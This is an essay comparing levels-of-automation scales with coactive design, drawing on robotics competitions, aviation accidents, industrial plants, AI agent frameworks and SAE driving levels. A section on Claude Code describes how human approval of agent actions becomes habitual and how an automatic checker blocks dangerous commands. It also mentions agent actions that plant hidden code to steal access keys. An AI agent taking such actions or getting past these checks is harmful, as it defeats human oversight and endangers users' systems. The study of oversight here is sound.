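The next two rounds used real robots. IHMC came second at the Trials in December 2013 and was best at two of the eight tasks. It decided early not to attempt the driving task, and it scored nothing on the ladder, which it had not had time to practise.

IHMC's Atlas also fell at the Trials, during the valve task. It had to squat to turn the valves, which put its knees at the limit of their strength, and the crew knew the right knee was faulty. They forgot to make the robot stand up before it walked, and the knee gave way.

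At the Finals in June 2015, teams had an hour to complete eight tasks. On the first day IHMC's robot completed seven but fell twice. It first fell on a course of cinder blocks, when a long step down pushed an ankle to its limit. The operators could have prevented this by changing the robot's posture first, but did not realise this step required it. The robot fell again on the stairs, and the team blamed rushing, a software bug and wobbling that the first fall had probably caused. The next day the team went more slowly and completed all eight tasks in 50 minutes and 26 seconds. It came second and won $1 million.

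Coactive design should help prevent falls like those in the valve task and on the cinder blocks, where the crew had the means to avoid falling but did not use them in time. An interdependence table can record that the operator must set the robot's posture, but somebody still has to notice when the robot needs a different one. At the Finals, a co-pilot helped with this by reading out steps from a checklist based on mistakes in practice runs while the main operator controlled the robot.

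Other teams had similar trouble. *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, collects teams' own accounts of the Finals. Operators on all of the top six teams, including IHMC, made major errors that led to a fall, a long delay, a reset or a failed task. Atkeson and colleagues concluded that operators were responsible for the robots' successes as well as many of their failures.

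The official ranking also ignores whether a robot needed physical help from people, which would matter in a disaster. After the fall on the cinder blocks, IHMC used a reset, which allowed people to help the robot. Atkeson and colleagues, some of whom competed for the rival team WPI-CMU, argue that a rescue robot is useless if people have to rescue it. By their count, WPI-CMU and Carnegie Mellon's Tartan Rescue, which officially finished third, were the only teams that attempted every task and would have got through both days without physical help.

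### Independent studies of the operators

A separate evaluation team studied how people worked with the robots at the Trials and the Finals. In the team's analysis of the Trials, Yanco, Norton and colleagues linked better results to more automation, fewer operators and more sensor fusion. Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors, for example by laying a video image over a laser scan so that the operator can judge distances.

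Norton, Ober and colleagues watched 20 of the 23 teams in their control rooms for *Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (2017). They noted each team's robot, control methods, operator strategies and sensor fusion, and broke the tasks into smaller parts of varying difficulty. They compared these features with the number of attempts, the time taken and any serious incidents. Teams did better when they balanced the operator's capabilities with the robot's, and when they combined sensor data in several displays with different viewpoints.

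The finding about viewpoints fits IHMC's experience in the virtual round. Its operators could look at a three-dimensional model of the scene from any angle. In the hose task, they issued 87 percent of their commands through that view. When the robot reached for the hose on a table, its hand hid the hose from the robot's camera, so the operator needed another angle to check the grasp.

Coactive design opposes automation only when it prevents people from giving help the work needs, so it doesn't necessarily conflict with the Trials analysis, which favours more automation. IHMC left balance entirely to the robot, and after the Finals it spent another year making Atlas more autonomous while keeping coactive interfaces. The two would conflict if teams did better with more automation even when it stopped the operator from noticing and correcting mistakes, but a general link between automation and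 good results doesn't show that.

The advice to use fewer operators is also ambiguous. IHMC had four people in its control room at the Finals, but only one controlled the robot directly. The others planned the run and gave reminders. An evaluator might count this as one operator or four.

The emphasis on balance at the Finals is closer to the coactive account, but it is easy to call a successful team balanced afterward. An interdependence table is more specific because it lists beforehand which parts of the task the operator can help with. The evaluators could have tested the idea by using such tables to predict which teams would struggle with which tasks. They compared many features across only 20 teams, so some of the links they found could be due to chance. Some could also have arisen because better teams made better choices in general.

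Atkeson and colleagues challenge coactive design more directly. They report that operators wanted to switch quickly between many levels of control, from moving single joints to choosing whole tasks. Yet they recommend that interfaces show as little information and offer as few choices as possible, and suggest that the best interface might be a large green go button and a much larger red stop button.

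Such an interface would have left out the joint control that IHMC needed in three of its hose runs. But every extra option gives a tired operator another chance to make a mistake. A designer could address both concerns by hiding rare options until the operator needs them. WPI-CMU's software helped its operators in another way, by freezing the robot when it detected that the robot was about to lose its balance. This gave the operator time to step in and prevented several falls.

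### Other explanations for IHMC's success

Team IHMC's high placing in three rounds is impressive, but it is the record of one team. Most of the details come from that team, and some of its members had invented coactive design. Johnson, Shrewsbury and colleagues (2017), in *Team IHMC's Lessons Learned from the DARPA Robotics Challenge*, say that the method helped them focus limited resources on the most important problems. They also acknowledge that the competition schedule left little room for experiments. Because no second IHMC team with the same engineers used a different method, the effect of coactive design can't be separated from the engineers' skill.

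Skill is probably the most important rival explanation. IHMC worked on walking first because its engineers were already strong in walking algorithms and had good simulation tools. It also had funding from DARPA, a laboratory copy of most of the Trials course, and operators who practised several times a day in the weeks before the Finals. A team with these advantages might have done well with any sensible design method.

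Hardware mattered more in the later rounds than in the virtual one. The winner of the Finals, Team KAIST from South Korea, had a robot that could roll on wheels over flat floors as well as walk, and its engineers had worked hard to keep the motors cool. Atlas could only walk, and its ankle limits made steps down difficult. IHMC finished ahead of the other teams that used Atlas, which is some evidence that its software and operators were unusually good. But this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the design method from the skill of the people who used it.

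The Robot Report describes IHMC's approach as a sliding scale of autonomy, in which the operator could take over when the robot was stuck. It also quotes Tony Stentz, the leader of Tartan Rescue, on his team's similar approach. Stentz thought the real advance was in robots and people working together, each doing what they were good at. IHMC and Tartan Rescue, two of the top three teams, therefore had similar ideas about sharing the work. This supports the idea of designing for joint work, but it makes the competition weaker evidence for coactive design as a particular method.

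### Interdependence in nuclear plants

Engineers outside robotics have also begun to analyse interdependence. The US Department of Energy's Idaho National Laboratory is helping nuclear plants use digital technology to cut costs. *A Review of Sociotechnical Approaches for Nuclear Power Plant Modernization* (Kovesdi, 2023) draws on an approach to dividing work between people and machines that Roth and colleagues published in 2019. Analysts using it study what the work requires, consider different ways to divide it, examine how people and automation depend on each other, and compare the trade-offs.

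Kovesdi proposes examining the interdependencies with two established methods instead of IHMC's colour-coded table. Decision ladders are diagrams that trace how people and machines get from information to a decision. System Theoretic Process Analysis is used to study how the parts of a system control each other and to find interactions that could be unsafe.

The laboratory's researchers used decision ladders for a major safety-related upgrade at a US plant. They traced the main decisions that licensed operators make when something disturbs the plant, then used these to set criteria for testing whether operators could still perform important safety actions by hand. For example, if an operator has to start a pump after pressure drops, the ladder could show which readings the operator needs first, and the test could check whether the new displays provide them in time.

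The laboratory's work shows that concern with interdependence has spread beyond the group that developed coactive design, but it does not test that group's method. The laboratory also still uses the older vocabulary, as when Kovesdi writes of using "increased levels of automation" to reduce staffing. The engineers who applied interdependence analysis to factory robots follow IHMC more closely, but they also used the method without comparing it with another.

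None of this work directly compares a coactive design with one based on levels. Researchers could make the comparison in Idaho National Laboratory's simulated control room. Given the same time and budget, some engineers would design automation for a procedure by choosing a level for each stage, while others would start from an interdependence table. Several groups would have to use each method, since a single talented group could otherwise decide the result. Licensed operators would then use all the designs, including in scenarios where the automation gives bad advice.

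## Levels in use in aircraft, industrial plants and AI agents

Several industries have tried working with levels of automation and reported the results. These reports can show where levels caused trouble for people running real equipment, but they have no control groups, so we can't tell from them whether another approach would have done better.

### Airlines that gave up rigid levels

An airliner has several automatic systems for managing its flight path. The autopilot steers the aircraft, the autothrottle sets the engine thrust, and the flight management system works out the route. The flight director shows the pilots what pitch and roll to aim for but does not steer the aircraft. Many airlines have a written policy on how much of this equipment their pilots should use.

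*Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013) includes a review of airlines' policies on the use of automation. Kathy Abbott, David McKenney and Paul Railsback chaired the working group, which brought together the FAA, airlines, manufacturers and a pilots' union. The group found that some airlines let pilots use whatever level of automation they considered appropriate, while others required the highest level possible in the circumstances. Even airlines with the same type of aircraft had markedly different policies.

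Several airlines first used a simple ranking with a rigid definition of each level. After training pilots and flying with these definitions, they concluded that the ranking assumed "a linear hierarchy that does not exist". Pilots can switch the systems on separately and in different combinations. If each of the four systems is either on or off, there are 2⁴ = 16 combinations, but a ranking that adds one system at a time has only five levels. For example, a ranking that adds the autopilot first has no level for a pilot who steers by hand with only the autothrottle on. The airlines rewrote their policies to let pilots choose a suitable combination without reference to levels.

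The same problem affects advice on what to do when something goes wrong. Some airlines tell confused pilots to switch off all automation and fly by hand until they understand the situation, which assumes that moving down the scale gives them back control. The group thought this might be too simple, because in some aircraft it could be better to disconnect the autopilot and leave the automatic thrust on.

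The group based this finding mainly on interviews. It did not say how many airlines had dropped their levels or whether those airlines flew more safely afterwards, so the finding is evidence only that rigid levels made poor instructions for pilots. It is also not fully independent of the critics, since Woods was one of the group's more than 30 members, though most of the others came from the FAA and the aviation industry.

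Levels have looked more useful in aviation when applied to a single kind of decision. In the National Academies' *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), a panel recommended high levels of automation for choosing actions in tasks with little uncertainty or risk. For riskier tasks, it wanted the computer to do no more than suggest a preferred option, which is level 4 on Sheridan and Verplank's list. Designers who chose a higher level would have to guard against problems such as loss of vigilance and skill. The level set an upper limit for one function, but the panel still needed a separate judgement of each task's risk.

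### The crash of Asiana flight 214

On 6 July 2013, two months before the working group delivered its report, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 struck a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco. Three of the 307 people on board died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that every automatic system involved had worked as designed.

The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) reports that the aircraft was too high on its approach. To descend faster, the pilot flying selected the autopilot's flight level change speed mode. The aircraft was below the altitude set in the system, so the autopilot started a climb. The pilot disconnected it and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle into HOLD, a mode in which it stays on but does not control the airspeed. The pilot then lowered the nose,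 and none of the three pilots watching the approach noticed that the autothrottle had changed mode.

At 500 feet the aircraft happened to be at its target speed of 137 knots and close to the right path. But its engines were idling, and it was descending at about 1,200 feet per minute when it needed about 700. Under the airline's rules the crew should have abandoned the approach at that point. They realised at about 200 feet that they were low and slow, but did not try to climb away until they were below 100 feet, which was too late.

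The pilots later told investigators that they had expected the autothrottle to maintain the selected speed. Cox, who investigated the crew's operation of the aircraft for the NTSB, explains in *Automation exceptions and flight path management* why it didn't. The 777's autothrottle has a wakeup feature that engages it if the speed stays below a set minimum for one second. Boeing made an exception for HOLD so that pilots could adjust the thrust without first disconnecting the autothrottle.

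A participant in the investigation describes an odd consequence of this exception in an Informa Markets article. If the pilots had disconnected the autothrottle completely, it would have become active again and added thrust. The autothrottle would also have returned to controlling the speed if both flight directors had been off at the same time, but one was still on.

| Arrangement after the pilot disconnected the autopilot | Automatic control of airspeed |
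|---|---|
| Autothrottle in HOLD, one flight director on (what happened) | None, and the speed fell to 109 knots |
| Autothrottle on, both flight directors off | Autothrottle maintains 137 knots |
| Autothrottle disconnected | Autothrottle engages when the speed falls below the minimum |

If the cockpit had displayed a single level of automation, the number would have been somewhere in the middle of the scale, because the autopilot was off and the autothrottle was on. The pilots thought they were steering by hand while the autothrottle controlled the speed, which is also in the middle of the scale, so the same number would have matched both what they believed and what was happening.

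A one-dimensional scale would also have been a poor guide to action. Switching off the second flight director or disconnecting the autothrottle would have counted as a reduction in automation, yet either could have restored automatic speed control.

Endsley recommends a separate level for each function, which would have correctly put speed control at level 1. But the cockpit already displayed accurate information, with the word HOLD in green in front of each pilot. The pilots missed it, and they did not know that HOLD disabled the wakeup feature. Many other 777 pilots whom the investigators interviewed didn't know this either. Boeing's manual was unclear about it, and the airline's training slides left it out. One instructor had run into the exception several times and taught it to his students, including the pilot flying, but the company never added it to its manuals. In coactive design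 terms, pilots could see the autothrottle's state but could not easily predict its behaviour.

The NTSB blamed the accident on the crew's management of the descent, the unintended deactivation of speed control, poor monitoring of the airspeed and the late attempt to climb away. It listed the complexity of the automation, training and fatigue as contributing factors. It did not blame a levels-of-automation scale. The day was clear, and by Cox's count 28 seconds passed between the speed falling below 137 knots and the crew adding power. A pilot who watched the airspeed could have saved the aircraft without understanding the autothrottle.

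However, the idea of a highest level did influence how Asiana's pilots flew. The airline recommended using as much automation as possible. The NTSB thought the pilot would most likely have noticed the falling speed and added power if he had practiced flying the 777 by hand more. Its *Safety Recommendation* (2014), a letter to the airline, asked for a policy with more manual flight. Cox later wrote in Aviation Week's *Trapped by Automation Policy* that the FAA now considers it a mistake to base policies on automation and wants airlines to base them on managing the flight path.

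In *Automation as alien*, Sheridan (2014) uses the crash to ask whether some automation is too complex for busy operators, with too many modes to keep track of. He also includes a nine-level version of his scale and treats the debate about keeping people in the loop as a choice of level. But his explanation of the crash does not depend on the scale, because pilots can lose track of modes at any level between the extremes.

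### Drilling rigs and control rooms

Engineers who automate oil drilling also considered using levels. A technical section of the Society of Petroleum Engineers spent five or six meetings reviewing the idea, including Sheridan and Verplank's list. At a workshop in September 2014, Clinton Chapman of the oil services company Schlumberger asked whether anyone present was finding the idea useful, and nobody said yes. When Jamieson asked from the audience whether he had understood correctly, Chapman replied that levels were an abstraction not "fit for purpose" for designing drilling automation.

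The only account of this exchange is by Jamieson and Skraaning, who are critics of levels, and it covers one meeting. They don't report how many people attended or what the engineers had tried to do with levels. The audience may also have stayed silent for reasons unrelated to the question. The verdict is some evidence against the usefulness of levels, because these engineers had spent several meetings looking for a use for them, but it may not represent the industry as a whole.

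Jamieson and Skraaning describe a similar difficulty in process plants, where safety protections, controllers, scripts and larger programs all act on the same equipment. They consider it guesswork to assign such a mixture to a level. A pump might start because a controller called for more flow, because a script reached its next step, or because a safety protection overrode both. The start is fully automatic in all three cases, so the level would not help an operator work out which program to stop.

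Their questions about nuclear control rooms, such as whether automation should communicate with one operator or the whole crew, point to a different gap, which is that Sheridan and Verplank's list covers only one human and one computer. Suppose the automation needs consent before it opens a valve. In one control room, the request appears on a single operator's screen, and in another it appears on a wall display that the whole crew can see. Both designs are at level 5, but only the second gives a supervisor the chance to catch a mistaken approval. It might also distract people who have other work to do, so a designer has to weigh both effects.

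Jamieson and Skraaning suspect that levels appeal to practitioners at first, but that practitioners stop using them after the conceptual phase of a design. Similarly, Kaber himself advised in 2019 using levels mainly at the start of a project.

### Five roles for the user of an AI agent

Levels are now also used to describe AI agents, programs that use an AI model to take actions such as searching the web, running code or sending messages. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers designed it to operate without the user's involvement. It distinguishes five levels by the role left to the user.

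They keep the agent's model, tools and computer the same throughout to show that the level is a design choice. They also keep the same request, which is to help the user understand how generative AI has affected the US economy.

| Level and user's role | What the agent does | How the user can intervene |
|---|---|---|
| 1, Operator | Suggests searches and summarises reports while the user does the research | Directs all the work |
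| 2, Collaborator | Drafts a plan and works on its share of the tasks | Edits the plan and the results, and can take over at any time |
| 3, Consultant | Leads the work and asks for the user's preferences and expertise | Comments, pauses the agent and requests changes |
| 4, Approver | Works alone except when it needs a password or a decision on a consequential action | Approves or refuses |
| 5, Observer | Does everything and finds its own way round obstacles | Reads the logs and can use an emergency off-switch |

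This framework does not confuse ability with permission, at least in its definitions. A capable agent can be at a low level if its developers make it ask before each action. Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from what they call agency, which depends partly on the tools an agent can use. An agent that can only operate a calculator has little agency, but high autonomy if it runs all day without supervision.

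Their proposed way of measuring autonomy repeats the confusion. An agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and if its score reaches a chosen threshold, it is at level 5. If it falls short, a user gives it more help in each round until it passes, and the kind of help it needed determines its level. But the need for help measures self-sufficiency. An incompetent agent that deletes files without asking might need constant help to pass, and so get a low level even though nothing restrains it. This is the over-trust corner of Bradshaw and colleagues' diagram, where a low level is most dangerous. The result also depends on the threshold. An agent that scores 80 percent alone is at level 5 if the threshold is 75 percent, and at a lower level if it is 90 percent.

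The measurement matters because Feng and colleagues want independent bodies to issue autonomy certificates stating the highest level at which an agent can operate. Developers would have to submit evidence of how the agent interacts with users. That evidence would be a better basis for a certificate than the amount of help the agent needs, since it could show whether the agent stops and asks the user.

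The objection that one level cannot cover different functions also applies to levels for AI agents. A user at level 4 can choose which actions need approval, so the agent may search freely but need consent to log in to a website. Each level also combines features that a developer could choose separately, such as who makes the plan, when the agent asks for help and whether the user can take over. An agent that never asks for help but lets the user take over at any moment would be at level 5 by the first feature and level 2 by the second.

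Feng and colleagues address interdependence more than the older scales do. They describe communication as most frequent and rich at level 2, so joint work does not simply fall as autonomy rises. They list design problems for each level, such as how to keep approvers from agreeing to everything without looking. They leave these problems open, but the list at least shows developers that choosing level 4 does not solve them. They also warn that levels 4 and 5 can carry similar risks if a dangerous action needs only a simple approval.

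### Replacing the level with a profile

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, describe each agent by four properties instead of one. Autonomy is its capacity to act without outside direction, and efficacy is its ability to affect its environment. Goal complexity is how complicated its goals can be, and generality is the range of tasks it can handle. They profile systems as different as AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and Waymo's driverless car.

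The profile captures differences that a level of autonomy does not. A program that recommends share trades and one that carries out trades worth millions differ greatly in efficacy, even if both run on the same model. Connecting an agent to new tools can therefore change its profile.

But the autonomy part of the profile is itself a single scale, with six levels that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted from the SAE levels. At the second level the system can do one automated task, at the third it can do a range of them, and at the top it can do all tasks without oversight. Ability and freedom from oversight increase together on this scale, so it can't describe a system with much of one and little of the other. Feng and colleagues describe their tireless calculator as highly autonomous, but it would be near the bottom of the scale because it does only one task.

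Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy score combines an agent's impact (constrained, intermediate or comprehensive) with its environment. The environment can be simulated, physical, or "mediated", meaning that people have to carry out what the agent suggests.

| Impact | Simulated | Mediated | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Intermediate | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Comprehensive | 3 | 4 | 5 |

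Every score in the table is *i* + *e* − 1, where *i* is the row number and *e* the column number. This gives a step up in impact the same weight as a step towards the physical world, much as averaging levels gives every stage the same weight. A program with complete control of a simulation and a robot with slight physical powers both score 3, but only the robot can break someone's finger. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call the scores heuristics and accept that the weights may need adjusting. A regulator could avoid the problem by scoring impact and environment separately.

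Other groups have continued to develop and adopt single scales. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which sorts companies' in-house agents by risk, uses Feng and colleagues' five levels, with stricter controls at higher levels. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several scales whose numbers do not match. A 2023 scale by Morris and colleagues describes the AI's role, which is consultant at level 2 and collaborator at level 3, while Feng and colleagues' scale describes the user's role, which is collaborator at level 2 and consultant at level 3. A customer who buys a "level 3 agent" might therefore get an agent that works as an equal partner or one that leads the work and asks the customer for advice.

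### How people supervise a coding agent

Usage data can show whether forms of human control rise and fall together, as a single scale would suggest. Some of the most detailed data come from Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic. At the time of the company's first study, the agent by default asked users to approve each action. Users could switch to automatic approval and could interrupt the agent while it worked.

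Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares users with different amounts of experience. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

| Form of supervision | Newer users | More experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
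| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Experienced users give the agent more autonomy by the first measure but step in more often by the second. Anthropic's explanation is that people stop approving each action in advance and start watching for trouble instead. A new user who has just approved a command has little reason to interrupt it.

A defender of levels could fairly reply that Sheridan and Verplank's list already separates consent at level 5 from veto at level 6, so more interruptions are to be expected after moving up. But then a higher level cannot be read as less human involvement, which is what a regulator would want the number to measure.

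The data do not show that experience caused either change. People who reach 750 sessions may have been more motivated or more skilled from the start, while others gave up. Anthropic adds that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction, and that the default setting pushed newcomers towards approving each action.

The shift to automatic approval could explain the whole rise in interruptions without anyone having become more watchful. As an invented example, suppose that users at every stage interrupted 21 percent of turns with automatic approval and 1 percent of the others. The overall rate would be 5 percent if automatic approval covered 20 percent of turns (0.2 × 21 + 0.8 × 1) and 9 percent if it covered 40 percent (0.4 × 21 + 0.6 × 1).

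An uncontrolled observational study can refute the claim that all forms of human control must decline together, because one real population in which they don't is enough to disprove it. But it can't show that experienced users catch more mistakes. To test that, researchers would have to randomly assign similar users to different forms of supervision and give them the same tasks, including some in which the agent makes mistakes.

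The agent's behaviour also affects how much control people have. Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stops to ask more often than users interrupt it. Anthropic concludes that the model, the user and the product together determine how much autonomy an agent exercises. If so, a certificate that covers only the agent and its environment leaves out the user's influence.

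Anthropic also had its model score nearly a million agent actions from 1 to 10 for both autonomy and risk. Routine checks of whether a system was running averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Attempts to plant hidden code that steals access keys also averaged 8.0 for autonomy, but 6.0 for risk. Many of the riskiest actions were probably security tests, and the scores are only a model's estimates. Even so, a rule that set controls by autonomy alone would apply the same controls to both groups.

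### When approval becomes a habit

An approval requirement gives a person control only if the person considers the request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of the agent's requests for permission to act but reject 39 percent of the whole plans it presents. In an Anthropic study of about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026, Claude Code use averaged 20 hours a week, which leaves a lot of time for approval to become automatic.

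Plans and permission requests are both at level 5 because the agent waits for consent in each case. People reject plans more often, perhaps because they think harder about them, though it could also be that most commands are harmless and plans leave more to disagree about.

To separate these explanations, Anthropic arranged a test with a known right answer. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

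Auto mode, in which a separate program checks each action and blocks those it judges dangerous, stopped 89 percent of the same commands. Anthropic sells the product and had reason to hope for this result. The testers were also working in a practice environment, where they may have been less careful than with their own files. But the test is better evidence about attention than the 97 percent figure, because approving the planted command was always a mistake.

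In August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for Claude Code. In this mode, a second program checks Claude Code's actions and can block them. Sheridan and Verplank's list has no position for a program that needs another program's approval, so this arrangement is hard to place on it. The person can still interrupt, and Claude Code returns to asking the person for approval if the checker blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to systems already in use.

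## The SAE levels on the road

SAE publishes its levels of driving automation partly to clarify what the person in the driver's seat has to do. The standard that defines the levels, which engineers usually call J3016, has rules about what a level means. People who call a car "Level 2" or "Level 4" often overlook these rules, and several of the main criticisms of the levels depend on them.

### How J3016 assigns a level

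J3016 starts from the dynamic driving task, which is what a driver does from moment to moment to operate a car in traffic. The task includes steering, controlling speed, watching and responding to the road, signalling to others with lights or the horn, and planning manoeuvres such as overtaking. It excludes deciding where to go and when to leave, so a navigation system that picks the route does not raise a car's level.

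The operational design domain is the set of conditions for which the manufacturer designed a feature. One feature might work only on motorways, in slow traffic and fair weather.

The fallback is the response when the feature fails or is about to leave those conditions. Either a person takes over the driving, or the person or the system brings the car to a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. A system that can drive can't necessarily bring the car to such a stop. For example, it might be able to follow a lane but be unable to reach the hard shoulder once its radar has failed.

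With these terms, an engineer can work out the level of a feature that drives in motorway traffic jams. If it controlled only the speed or only the steering, it would be at Level 1. It controls both, so it is at least at Level 2. It also monitors the road and responds to what happens there, which puts it at Level 3 or above. If it ever relies on the driver to take over, such as when the jam clears, it is at Level 3, and if it can always reach a safe stop by itself, it is at Level 4. It can't be at Level 5 because it works only in motorway jams.

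An SAE level describes the feature in use, not the car. For Levels 1 to 4, SAE considers the level incomplete without the operating conditions. It calls the two together, as in "Level 3 in heavy motorway traffic", a usage specification.

Automatic emergency braking, electronic stability control and lane-keeping assistance don't count towards the level because they intervene only for a moment. Warnings don't count because they leave all the driving to the driver, and ordinary cruise control doesn't count because it holds a speed without responding to other traffic. A car with all of these features is still at Level 0, but it might avoid crashes better than a car with a Level 2 feature and no automatic emergency braking.

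The manufacturer assigns the level, based on how it intends the feature to work. SAE explains that no set of tests could conclusively determine the level. If a Level 5 feature came to a road it could not handle, it would not automatically drop to Level 4. Someone who falls asleep while a Level 3 feature is driving still counts as the person who has to take over. A prototype Level 4 feature is still at Level 4 when a test driver supervises it on public roads, although the test driver has to watch the road as closely as the driver of a Level 2 car.

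It is sensible to describe a product by its design intent, but other road users care more about what actually happens. A pedestrian who steps in front of the prototype may depend on the test driver paying attention, yet the label "Level 4" does not indicate that anyone needs to.

### Whether a higher level is better

SAE states that the levels are "nominal, rather than ordinal". A nominal scale only names categories, while an ordinal scale also puts them in order. SAE does not claim that Level 4 is better than Level 3, uses more advanced technology or will arrive later, and it rules out fractional levels such as Level 2.5.

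This disclaimer goes too far in one respect. If the operating conditions stay the same, the levels up to Level 4 are ordered, because at each one the system takes over another part of the driver's job. The names Partial, Conditional, High and Full also suggest an order. SAE itself writes of a "step-wise progression" when it explains how it adapted the levels from an earlier German scale, to which it added Level 5.

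The order of the levels is not informative when operating conditions differ. SAE treats the division of roles and the operating conditions as two independent axes but combined them into one set of levels for simplicity. This creates the same general ranking problem as before, with two axes instead of four stages. In SAE's own example, driverless airport shuttles have run at Level 4 for decades because they follow a fixed course and barriers keep everything else off it. A Level 3 feature that drives on open roads in mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to build, yet it has the lower number.

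Toshiyuki Inagaki, a Japanese researcher on how people work with automation, raised the same concern in his 2018 lecture slides, *何のための自動運転？ 誰のための自動運転？* ("What is automated driving for, and for whom?"). He warns against assuming that a higher number means a higher standard and suggests that SAE should have called the levels "modes". J3016 already offers "category" as an alternative to "level", but numbers from 0 to 5 would suggest an order whichever word was used.

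### Roads, rules and remote staff

Another criticism is that the levels draw attention to autonomy and away from the other things a system needs to work. Because Level 5 is at the top, governments and investors may treat it as the goal and ask when it will arrive. They may spend less time on where automated driving would be useful, who would benefit and what the roads would need. Good lane markings, detailed maps, predictable cyclists and control-centre staff can matter as much as better software, but improving them may not change a system's level.

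J3016 gives examples of human help that a vehicle's level doesn't show. A Level 4 vehicle with no driver comes to unannounced roadworks and can't find a way round. A person in a remote centre sends it a new path, and it continues. In another example, a vehicle stops for a large object in its lane, and a remote assistant sees through its cameras that the object is an empty bag. SAE counts both vehicles as Level 4 because they still do all the driving and can reach a safe stop by themselves.

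The level therefore depends on who gets the vehicle to safety when something goes wrong, which may not be who gets it to its destination. A taxi company that needs one remote assistant for every two cars and a company that needs one for every hundred could both operate at Level 4. The difference would greatly affect their costs, and it would matter to a city that wanted to know what would happen if the data network failed.

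Safe Autonomy (2021), a blog about self-driving vehicle safety, gives the more extreme example of a Level 4 car that pulls over every kilometre and waits for a driver to bring it back up to speed. The car would meet the definition, but few people would want to own it, and it would not necessarily be very safe while waiting in the breakdown lane for its driver to wake up.

Part of this criticism applies to people who misuse the levels rather than to the standard. SAE avoids the word "autonomous" in J3016, partly because some systems depend on communication or cooperation with others outside the vehicle and are better described as "cooperative". It covers such features in a separate document, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (2025). But J3016 deliberately gives less detail about operating conditions than about roles, and someone who hears only "Level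 4" learns nothing about those conditions.

### When nobody answers a request to take over

When a Level 3 system reaches its limits, it issues a request to intervene and continues driving for at least several seconds. SAE defines the level by the expectation that the person in the driver's seat will then respond appropriately, and does not require the car to do anything in particular if the person doesn't respond.

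Inagaki considers it unrealistic to expect a Level 3 driver who has not been watching the road to understand the situation and take control within ten seconds. In that time a car covers 167 metres at 60 km/h and 333 metres at 120 km/h. Professionals can also fail to take over safely. In 2009 the autopilot of Air France flight 447 disconnected after its airspeed readings became inconsistent, and the aircraft crashed after the pilots handled it badly. Inagaki also asks whether people could concentrate on work, or relax, in a car that might need them to take over at any moment, since Level 3 loses much of its appeal if they cannot.

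Inagaki and Sheridan compared four ways of designing the request. They applied the ten levels to a single decision, whether the system should hand over control. The "immediate" design in the table is at level 6.5, an extra level for a machine that announces an action while carrying it out.

| Design | What the request tells the driver | What happens if the driver does not respond |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Take over within a set time | The system switches off when the time is up, and nobody controls the car |
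| Confirmed (level 5) | Take over, and the system will switch off once it detects that you are driving | The system keeps control and heads for a safe stop |
| Refusable (level 6) | Take over within a set time, or refuse | The system switches off when the time is up, but after a refusal it heads for a safe stop |
| Immediate (level 6.5) | Take over now, because the system is switching off | The system is already off, and nobody controls the car |

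They ranked the designs by expected utility, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability and added up. The argument is easy to reconstruct. Let *p* be the probability that the driver takes over and *v* the probability that the driver refuses, if the design allows it. Let *a* be the value of a takeover by the driver, *b* the value of having the system head for a safe stop, and *c* the cost of a car that nobody controls. The first three designs then have these expected utilities:

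Basic: *pa* − (1 − *p*)*c*

Refusable: *pa* + *vb* − (1 − *p* − *v*)*c*

Confirmed: *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*

The refusable design beats the basic one by *v*(*b* + *c*), and the confirmed design beats the refusable one by (1 − *p* − *v*)(*b* + *c*). The immediate design comes last because it gives the driver the least time. Suppose that out of 100 drivers, 90 would take over, 4 would refuse if they could, and 6 would not respond. The basic design would leave 10 cars with nobody in control, the refusable design would leave 6, and the confirmed design would leave none.

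This ranking is unsurprising, because in the best design somebody or something is always driving. It assumes that heading for a safe stop is better, even if only slightly, than leaving the car uncontrolled (*b* + *c* > 0). It also assumes that drivers respond equally often in all three designs, which is more doubtful, because people who know that the car will stop by itself might take longer to put down their phones.

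Inagaki also considers having the car slow down as it issues the request, which should give the driver more time and make a takeover more likely. This helps in the basic and refusable designs. In the confirmed design, it helps only if the driver would handle the situation better than the system (*a* > *b*), because otherwise it encourages a less reliable driver to take control.

The best design did not fit SAE's levels at the time. In the 2016 edition, the driver was the fallback at Level 3, while a Level 4 system had to handle the fallback without relying on the driver to intervene. A system that requested the driver's help but could handle the fallback without it fit neither level, although it had fit "High Automation" in the 2014 edition. Inagaki and Sheridan proposed either widening Level 3 to include such a system or adding a level between 3 and 4.

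SAE has since closed much of this gap. SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) lists clearer language on the difference between Levels 3 and 4 as one of the main changes in the current edition. A Level 4 feature can now prompt the person to resume driving, as long as it can reach a safe stop if nobody does. Safe Autonomy also notes that a Level 3 system that always reached a safe stop would, by definition, be Level 4.

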